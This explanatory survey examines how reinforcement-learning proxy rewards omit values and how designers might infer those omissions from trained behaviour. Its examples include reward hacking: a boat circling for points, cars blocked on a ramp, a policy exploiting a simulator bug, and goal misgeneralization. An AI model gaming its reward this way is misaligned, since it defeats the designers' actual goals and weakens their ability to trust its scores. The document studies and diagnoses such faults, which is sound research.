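# Inferring What a Reward Function Left Out from the Behaviour of the System Trained on It

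## Proxy rewards and the values they leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Engineers use the method on game-playing programs, robots, driving software and the language models behind chatbots. In most of these uses nobody can write down everything that makes an outcome good, so the designers use a simpler score, called the proxy reward. The true reward, which exists only as an ideal, would score outcomes as the designers value them.

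Systems trained on a proxy reward sometimes do things their designers neither expected nor wanted. Such behaviour may be a nuisance or a danger, but it is also evidence of what the reward left out. If a self-driving car lurches away from every junction, a reasonable guess is that its reward had no term for passenger comfort. Statistics, econometrics and AI research all have tools for making such diagnoses with some rigour and checking whether they hold up.

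### Rewards, policies and features

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. Running a policy produces a sequence of situations and actions. The reward function scores each step, and the total is called the return. A policy's quality is its average return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many learning algorithms as, roughly, a loop of two steps: estimate how well the current policy scores, then change it to score better. After enough rounds, the result is a trained optimizer, a policy that raises the reward.

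That loop never uses the true reward, and the system doesn't have to understand where its score is faulty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the method only has to be able to produce the relevant behaviour and favour it. If a scorer gives credit for length without properly checking correctness, answers can get longer whether engineers use the scorer to update a model's weights, pick among candidate answers or rewrite a prompt.

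A feature is a measurable property of an outcome, such as distance covered, number of collisions or fuel burnt. The simplest way to combine features is a linear reward, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = w₁ × progress + w₂ × collisions + w₃ × fuel

Here w₁ is positive and the other two weights are negative. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the true reward and the proxy this same form and lets them differ only in their weights. An omitted objective is then a feature with a nonzero weight in the true reward and a zero weight in the proxy. Researchers also use the linear form in practice. Knox and colleagues asked researchers working on driving how they had arrived at their rewards, and received replies about eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had started from a linear reward and adjusted it by hand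 until the car drove acceptably.

Instead of writing a chatbot's reward by hand, engineers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The learned reward is still a proxy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the practice rests on the belief that what paid labelers reward in a controlled setting mirrors what users want.

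### Four faults

A proxy can depart from the true reward in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest fault is an omitted objective. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that has a term for progress towards the destination but none for the passengers' experience. This reward doesn't penalise harsh acceleration, so the trained car may accelerate harshly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the same fault in a language model for legal reasoning. The reward measured surface features of legal writing and didn't penalise the model for failing to commit to an answer. After training, the model's replies had more citations and jargon, and they ran to the length limit without reaching a conclusion. The share of replies in the required answer format fell by 79.1 percentage points, which accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. On the few questions it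 still answered, the model was slightly more accurate than before, so its legal ability had probably survived, but the reward gave it no incentive to answer.

A reward function can also include a feature but give it too much or too little weight. Knox and colleagues tested published driving rewards by comparing a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could make this comparison, seven scored the crash higher. They estimated that even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

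Sometimes designers identify the right concern but measure it badly, which produces a mismeasured feature. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy measured average velocity. Small neural networks learned to merge in a way that slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp. This raised average velocity, because the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

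The remaining fault is a spurious reward, which gives credit for something that the true reward does not value. It often comes from reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way because the final goal may come too rarely for a system to learn from it. Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, for instance a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for a stepping stone makes it optimal to stay there, because moving on to the real goal commits the policy to a very long spell elsewhere, which lowers its average reward.

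In a classic example, OpenAI trained a policy on the video game CoastRunners, which most people understand to be about finishing a race quickly. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the policy steered the boat into a lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. Scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one is called reward hacking.

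Two faults in a reward function can lie behind a single anomaly, as with the circling. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best, which makes them a spurious reward. The reward function also omitted any reward for finishing the race. A large enough reward for finishing might have ended the circling. Removing the points for targets would also have ended it, but would have left the policy with no reward at all.

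### Why omissions tend to produce extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective leaves out some of a system's variables, optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

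Suppose, for example, that we split 12 units of a resource among three goods. True value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the first two goods. An optimizer starts from the split (2, 2, 8) and moves units from the third good to the other two in equal parts.

| Split | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
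| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The starting split has too much of the third good, so for the first half of the way, moving units out of it raises both the proxy and the true value. True value peaks at (4, 4, 4), but the proxy keeps rising past that point, so the optimizer carries on. True value is back at its starting level when 0.89 units of the third good remain, and then it drops steeply, because a good is worth more per unit the scarcer it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimization for this pattern, in which the true objective gets better and then worse.

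Omitting the third good is the extreme case of underweighting it, and even a small weight would have helped. With half its proper weight, the proxy's optimum leaves 1.33 units of the third good and a true value of 5.77, which is higher than at the start. With a tenth of its proper weight, 0.06 units remain and the true value is 5.13.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person cares about some number of attributes of the world, and true value is continuous and rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits the possible combinations and tightens continuously as any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its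 minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that could be used to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy reward, so optimization would not have finished.

An omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. Their main theorem is that, for any level of true value, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true value down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable.

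A world usually meets that condition because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that value and resource use both add up attribute by attribute, and that the marginal resource use of each attribute stays above some positive minimum. In the square-root example, the third good does end at its floor, but that floor is zero, so the damage stops at 4.90.

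"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began, and this happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes. This loss doesn't occur if the optimizer can hold the omitted attributes constant and the proxy matches true value at those levels. The harm therefore comes from diverting resources away from omitted attributes, and an omitted attribute that doesn't compete with anything in the proxy may not change at all.

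Russell's claim therefore needs the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises another doubt about it. The variables left out of the objective are likely to take extreme values when the system maximizes or minimizes the variables in it, driving them to unusual values. This is less obviously so when the variables in the objective only need to reach ordinary, plausible values.

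The strength of the optimizer matters too. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, and true reward fell in five of the nine as the optimizer got stronger. Two proxies left out part of the true reward entirely, one the political harm of COVID restrictions and the other the economic cost of diabetes treatment. True reward fell with both of these, but with only one of the four proxies that had a wrong weight. Nine hand-built cases are few, and longer training eventually lowered true reward in one of the cases that had seemed harmless. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, while public signs of infection were still low. That kept both hospital use and average restrictions down, but caused political harm that the proxy did not include.

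Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. The table shows a mild version of this, since an optimizer too weak to get past (4, 4, 4) would have looked completely successful.

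Inferring an omission from an extreme outcome is riskier than predicting an extreme outcome from an omission. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include every attribute people care about and get only the trade-offs wrong. Among the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, even the one people like least is the maximum of some such proxy. For example, a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, with a reward that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. An owner who saw this would probably conclude, wrongly, that somebody had forgotten to put satisfaction in the reward. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one.

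Anyone who knows there were three goods and sees the split (6, 6, 0) can identify the missing one. The designers of a real system have the proxy and the behaviour, but no list of the goods. An outcome has many measurable properties, and several may have unusual values, some for reasons unrelated to the reward. Can the designers still infer the missing good from an extreme outcome?

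## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a missing value

An observer cannot infer a missing value from behaviour alone. Since training never uses the true reward, the policy depends only on the proxy, the environment and the learning procedure. Suppose two people train identical robots on the same proxy, in identical houses, with the same random numbers. One of them hates broken crockery and the other doesn't mind it. Both robots end up with the same policy, so nobody could tell from it which owner hates broken crockery.

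In terms of probability, for someone who already knows the proxy, the environment and the training process, the policy adds nothing:

P(true reward | proxy, environment, training, policy) = P(true reward | proxy, environment, training)

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) similarly argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who can already predict a person's actions perfectly learns nothing by watching them. Designers can rarely predict what a training run will produce, so the policy may well surprise them. But they would be surprised by what their proxy leads to, which they could have worked out in advance with enough computing power.

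Evidence about the true reward has to come from people. The owner's objection to the broken crockery is evidence because it depends on what the owner values. The designer's choice of proxy is also evidence, because the designer made it with some purpose in mind, and inverse reward design uses this evidence.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Applied to a trained optimizer, the method can at best recover the proxy. That is useful when the proxy is a learned model that nobody fully understands, but it doesn't reveal what the proxy left out. To learn about the true reward, designers would have to apply the method to people, who act on their own values, though imperfectly.

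### One objection fits many omissions

Suppose a robot moves boxes around a house and has two plans available.

| Plan | Progress | Breakage | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy counts only progress, so the trained robot picks plan A. The people in the house would have preferred B. If their true reward is progress minus w for each unit of breakage and v for each unit of noise, they prefer B when

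8 − v > 10 − 3w − 5v, or more simply 3w + 4v > 2.

Many pairs of penalties satisfy this. People may care only about breakage (w = 1, v = 0) or only about noise (w = 0, v = 1). They may mind both slightly (w = v = 0.3), in which case neither would have been enough on its own. Even w = −1 and v = 2, which would mean that they enjoy breakage but hate noise, is consistent with the objection, though common sense rules it out.

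The objection does exclude w = v = 0. If more progress is always better, something other than progress must matter to these people, but it needn't be on the designers' list. Plan A may also have used more electricity or taken the robot past a sleeping child. And if progress beyond 8 is harmful, perhaps because the boxes arrive before anyone is ready for them, the proxy has no missing feature.

A new situation can narrow the set if it separates breakage from noise. Suppose the choice is between plan C, with progress 10, breakage 3 and noise 1, and plan D, which has the same scores as B. The noise is equal, so people prefer D only if 3w > 2, meaning w is above 2/3. This would show that breakage matters, but not whether noise does, because a w above 2/3 is already enough to explain the objection to plan A. If people prefer C instead, w is below 2/3. Breakage then can't account for all of the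 original objection, so v must be above zero.

Changing the amount of progress at stake narrows the range of possible penalties further. If people prefer D to C but would switch to C if its progress were 11, w lies between 2/3 and 1. A value is identifiable when no other value fits the evidence equally well. Comparisons like these never make w identifiable, but they can narrow its range as far as anyone is likely to need.

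Comparisons can separate the weight on breakage, w, from the weight on noise, v, only if the right situations exist. If noise in this house is always exactly twice the breakage, every choice depends on the sum w + 2v, and no number of comparisons will determine w and v separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point about reward models that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the kinds of pairs that people compared.

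A designer who guesses wrong may not find out for some time. Suppose the designer decides that noise was the problem and adds a noise penalty of 1. The robot now scores plan A at 5 and plan B at 7, so it picks B and the complaints stop. But when it has to choose between plans C and D, it scores them at 9 and 7 and picks C, which is quiet but breaks three things.

The objection itself can also mislead. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice between two options as follows:

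log-odds of choosing the first = attention × difference in reward + default

The default is a tendency to choose an option regardless of its reward. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model therefore helps identify the rewards. For example, someone in the next room might object to plan A because of the noise without seeing the breakage, so their objection wouldn't reveal that they would have minded the breakage more.

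### Different rewards, same behaviour

Instead of asking for objections, designers could watch how people do the job themselves and infer a reward function from that, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have done similar work for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that they share a basic difficulty, which is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

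Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes no decision. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state of the world and adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Here γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 by which rewards shrink for every step of delay. The credit for entering a state cancels against the charge for leaving it one step later. What remains at the end is minus the Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

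Another, less obvious kind of equivalence is called redistribution. Suppose a vase breaks half the time when someone carries it. One reward subtracts 2 points if the vase breaks, and another subtracts 1 point for carrying it, whether or not it breaks. Both subtract 1 point on average, so they lead to the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

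An observer who sees only optimal behaviour learns less than this ranking. Two reward functions can make the same action best in every state but differ in how much worse they make the alternatives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from watching a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero. In general, the observer can infer only which action the learner prefers in each state. So if a person never breaks a vase, an observer can tell that they prefer not to, but not how much progress they would give up to avoid it.

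Mistakes can supply the missing information if people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its value. Under a closely related assumption, and with the environment and discount rate known, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour determines the reward up to a potential.

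Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that under the standard models of behaviour the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the inferred reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that nothing guarantees it will work in a new one. The first vase reward belongs to a person who cares about the vase, and the second to a person who dislikes carrying it. Nobody could distinguish them on the original floor. If somebody then pads the floor so that the vase breaks only one time in ten, the first reward deducts 0.2 points on average and the second still deducts 1.

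Observing people in more environments reduces the ambiguity about what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that an observer who has seen optimal behaviour under every possible way the environment could work is left with only harmless ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward. Even a few well-chosen environments can rule out many candidate reward functions.

Knowing a system's reward isn't enough to predict how it will behave in a new environment, because its behaviour also depends on its model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit everything the doctors have observed. In one,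 the first treatment works for 20 percent of the new patients and the second for 80 percent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The AI's goal is the same under both models, but its best choice differs. An anomaly that appears after a change of environment may therefore come from the system's model of the world rather than from a fault in its reward.

### Small errors in the model of the person

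All these inferences depend on an assumed link between what people want and what they do, and no such assumption is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether a small error in this assumption leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in reverse).

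Their first result is that if the observed policy may contain any error, however small, no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a distance even slightly below 1 between the inferred reward function and the true one. For example, someone who chooses plan B 51 times in 100 behaves almost exactly like someone who chooses it 49 times, yet they have opposite preferences. The same small error would not reverse the inferred preference of someone who chooses B 95 times in 100.

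The discount rate causes more trouble. If the observer assumes a rate that differs at all from the person's own, the error can reach about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. This applies in any environment where actions make a difference, because potential shaping cancels out only at the rate it was designed for. Suppose Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, and the observer assumes a rate of 0.99 when the person's rate is 0.98. At 0.99 the extra term makes no difference, so the observer treats rewards with and without it as equivalent. At 0.98 it leaves a surplus of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, for every step that ends in the kitchen. The observer could therefore wrongly conclude that the person values being in the kitchen. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an observer could easily be wrong by 0.01.

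Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how the environment works, such as the chance that a vase breaks. Under Boltzmann rationality, mistakes about how random a person's choices are are harmless because they only rescale the inferred reward.

These theorems describe worst cases, so they show that a small mistake can produce a terrible inference, but not how often it will. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the trouble, as long as the true reward is still among them. The example with the boxes did this by allowing only progress, breakage and noise, which ruled out a preference for kitchens. This restriction is risky when looking for an omitted objective, because the designer has already left something out of one list of features and could leave something out of the second.

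### Preferences or mistakes

When people make systematic mistakes, an observer has to decide which of their actions to discount. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student clearly didn't want to lose sleep and miss the deadline, but an observer needs some knowledge of how people plan to see that the student underestimated the work.

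Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never reveal a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The easiest one to construct produces the policy whatever the reward is. So if the planner could be anything, watching the person rules out no reward. They add that whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

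Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy. In another, the person wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length. For example, a person who hates breakage and skilfully avoids it behaves exactly like one who loves breakage and consistently fails to cause it.

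The argument has a gap, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and their reasons are qualitative. If human behaviour does come from something like a reward and a planner, the sensible explanation could be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could explain the whole history of the universe with the single law that exactly those events happen, but few people would give up on simplicity in physics for that reason.

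The comparison with physics is limited. An absurd explanation of a person can predict their behaviour perfectly well, which is enough for someone who only wants predictions. But a designer needs to know the reward separately, to build something that serves the person better than their own habits do. The gap also doesn't affect the mirror image, which is about as short as the sensible explanation, however long that is.

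Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires something besides observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even the weak assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to dismiss the explanation that the person loves breakage.

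Shah and colleagues tried to infer rewards using only a few assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the person's reward on some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and used it to infer rewards in a simple navigation task. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

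Designers who investigate a trained optimizer have an easier task in one respect, since they usually know its proxy and how they trained it. But it is still hard to tell why people object to its behaviour. An objection to plan A is a reason to change the reward if the person dislikes noise, but not if they wrongly believe that a loud robot is about to break down.

### Omissions that nobody notices

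Leaving an objective out of a reward function may never lead anyone to object to the system's behaviour. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. One incomplete proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

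| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic and bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A robot can game the attic proxy by cleaning only the attic, which scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would much prefer the two rooms. The other proxy also omits the kitchen, but a robot cannot raise its score on that proxy while lowering the true reward. To raise the score, it must clean at least one more of the rooms the proxy includes, and the most it can lose in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth no more to the owner. Whether a proxy can be gamed also depends on the owner's values. If a clean kitchen were worth 1.5 points to the owner, a robot that switched from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic would raise its proxy score and leave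 the owner worse off.

The second proxy is still incomplete, so a robot trained on it has no reason to clean the kitchen. An owner who looks in the kitchen will notice this, but a designer will miss it if they check only whether increasing the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

The second proxy is safe only if the robot never randomizes. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when every randomized policy is available, the only proxies that cannot be gamed are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score all policies the same. Any omission that changes the ranking therefore makes a failure possible, though training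 may never produce it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that it is far from certain that a proxy that can be gamed will be gamed.

A lack of anomalies therefore doesn't show that a reward is complete, but it can still be informative in some circumstances. If the people in the house had been happy with plan A, 3w + 4v would have to be below 2. Assuming that nobody enjoys breakage or noise, the breakage penalty w would then be below 2/3 and the noise penalty v below 1/2. But if the robot had only ever worked in a house with nothing fragile in it, every plan would have had a breakage score of zero, and we could learn nothing about w from years without a complaint.

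## Ruling out causes other than the reward

An unwanted behaviour is evidence that the reward left out a value only if the reward caused the behaviour. A trained optimizer can also misbehave because training stopped too early, it generalized wrongly from its training situations, the software has a bug, or it already behaved that way before training began. A designer who responds to any of these by adding a term to the reward may fail to fix the problem and make a sound reward worse.

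### Scoring the anomaly

Designers can separate many of these cases with a calculation that requires no further training. They compute the training reward for a record of the anomaly and for a record of what they wanted the system to do in the same situation. If the anomaly scores higher, the reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and more training would not help. If it scores lower, the system is doing badly even by the reward it was trained on, so the designers should look first at the training and the software.

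In the box-moving robot example, plan A scores 10 on the proxy and plan B scores 8, so the proxy explains why the robot picked plan A. If the robot had picked a plan with progress 6 and breakage 3, the missing breakage penalty would not explain the choice, because plan B scores higher even without the penalty.

Knox and colleagues include this kind of comparison among eight sanity checks for reward functions. If people agree that one trajectory (a complete record of situations and actions) is better than another, the reward should rank them the same way. In another check, used when trained policies show a pattern of undesirable behaviour, the designer asks whether the reward explicitly encourages it. A reward that fails either check is faulty. But Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute only as a warning, which seems right, since omitting it may not change which behaviour scores best.

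A tie in reward between the anomaly and the intended behaviour is easy to misread, because an omitted objective can produce a tie as well as a higher score for the anomaly. Suppose the robot breaks a plate on a route that is no faster than the safe one. The proxy doesn't count breakage, so both routes score the same and the robot has no reason to avoid the plate. A small penalty for breakage would probably solve the problem.

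The comparison can also go wrong if the demonstration of the intended behaviour is poor. A slow demonstration may score below the anomaly, even though a skilled one would score above it. Designers should use the highest-scoring example of the intended behaviour they can find, and average over many runs when luck affects the score.

A high-scoring anomaly doesn't always mean the reward needs changing. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on. This scored very well, so the scoring test would have identified the reward as the cause, but fixing the simulator would have ended the behaviour. Investigators can help rule out such cases by checking whether the anomaly could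 happen where the system will be used.

### A pit worth 5 and a pit worth 20

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which two causes produce the same anomaly. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode and normally subtracts 10 points. Rewards shrink by 5 percent for every step of delay. The agent keeps an estimate of how good each move is in each cell and updates it after every step. It explores by moving at random in 30 percent of steps, and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimate.

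Students can edit the rewards. Jueng made a pit worth +5 in one case and +20 in another. In each case, the agent learned to go to a pit in all ten training runs, which differed only in their random numbers, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching.

The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. If the pit is worth R, the best possible returns are

nearest pit: 0.95³ × R − 0.285 = 0.857R − 0.285

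goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.603 = 6.38

where the subtracted numbers are the discounted costs of the steps. With R = 5, the pit returns only 4.00, so an agent that had learned the task properly would go to the goal. With R = 20, the pit returns 16.86 and going there is the best policy. The two options are equal when R is 7.774.

The agent in the +5 case had not explored enough. The pit is close to the start and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. A bug is unlikely, because Jueng had already tested the learning method with the original rewards and a much longer training run, and it chose an optimal move in 98.5 percent of cells on average. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

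Even on that diagnosis, the edited reward contributed to the failure. It gives the agent 5 points for falling into a pit, and with the original penalty the agent learns to reach the goal. Changing the reward would therefore have prevented the failure, and more exploration might have too. The scoring test can establish whether a perfect optimizer would behave the same way, which is what matters for finding an omitted objective. It can't establish whether a different reward would have made the task easier to learn. Even with the +5 for the pit, the edited reward ranks the goal higher, so the agent's behaviour is not evidence that the reward undervalues the goal.

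Because the grid has only 25 cells, Jueng could calculate the best policy exactly. Nobody can do this for a self-driving car or a chatbot, but one better-scoring alternative is enough to show that an anomaly is not optimal. In the +5 case, someone could have written out a route to the goal by hand and seen that it scored 6.38, against 4.00 for the anomaly. If a search finds no better alternative, the designers can be less certain of the result, because they may have missed one.

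### Goals that matched the reward in training

A well-trained agent can also score badly in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went without difficulty to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralization. The system is still competent, unlike a half-trained agent, but it pursues a goal that matched the reward in training and departs from it elsewhere.

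*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains how ordinary training can allow this. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training never reaches a perfect score, so if it typically stops within 0.01 of a perfect score, this mouse can pass as fully trained. The paper proves that such a policy can exist whenever the unusual mazes are rare enough, but not that training will find it.

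A designer who scored the mouse over the whole training set would therefore see almost nothing wrong. The scoring test has to use the maze where the anomaly happened and measure regret, which is the best possible return in that maze minus the return the policy got. A mouse that runs past the cheese has high regret.

Designers can also use regret to reduce misgeneralization. A second program can look for mazes in which the mouse's regret is high and train the mouse on those, instead of on mazes drawn at random. In theory, a policy that comes close to minimizing the worst regret cannot misgeneralize badly in any maze of the kind considered. In experiments, existing methods of this sort were more reliable than random sampling but still sometimes failed. Changing the mazes can also help identify the cause of an anomaly. If the anomaly disappears when designers train on more unusual mazes without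 changing the reward, the reward probably didn't need a new term.

All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice. If the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because that was where they always put the cheese, the mouse would behave in the same way. But running past the cheese would then score higher than going to it, and the fault would lie in the reward. When the reward is a learned model, someone also has to check whether its score for an unusual situation makes sense, since it may not have learned from any similar examples.

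### Why a fault may show in only some runs

A faulty reward that is harmless for a weak optimizer can be harmful for a stronger one, so even when most training runs turn out well, the bad ones are not necessarily due to chance or a bug. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2022 in four simulated environments they built, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. With four of their nine faulty proxies, the behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold and true reward fell sharply. The networks that stopped the merging car on the ramp were past such a threshold.

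Factors other than size also mattered. In one traffic simulation, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More widespread COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. The scoring test handles near-ties like these badly. The more capable policy gained little on the proxy, so people would have had to look at the true reward to see any harm.

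Checking the reward on ordinary behaviour would not have given much warning either. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation across runs of the same policy, and reward hacking happened anyway. Scoring the bad behaviour from one run against the good behaviour from another is more informative. If both runs used the same reward and the bad behaviour scores higher, the good run was good only because its optimizer hadn't found the higher-scoring behaviour.

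Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a reference policy, a smaller network whose behaviour people had found acceptable. The detector compared the reference policy's action probabilities with those of the tested policy in each situation the tested policy reached. Its score was either the average or the range of these differences. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a problematic policy scored higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

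| Simulation and fault | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging traffic, velocity measured only near the merge | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging traffic, velocity in place of commute time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
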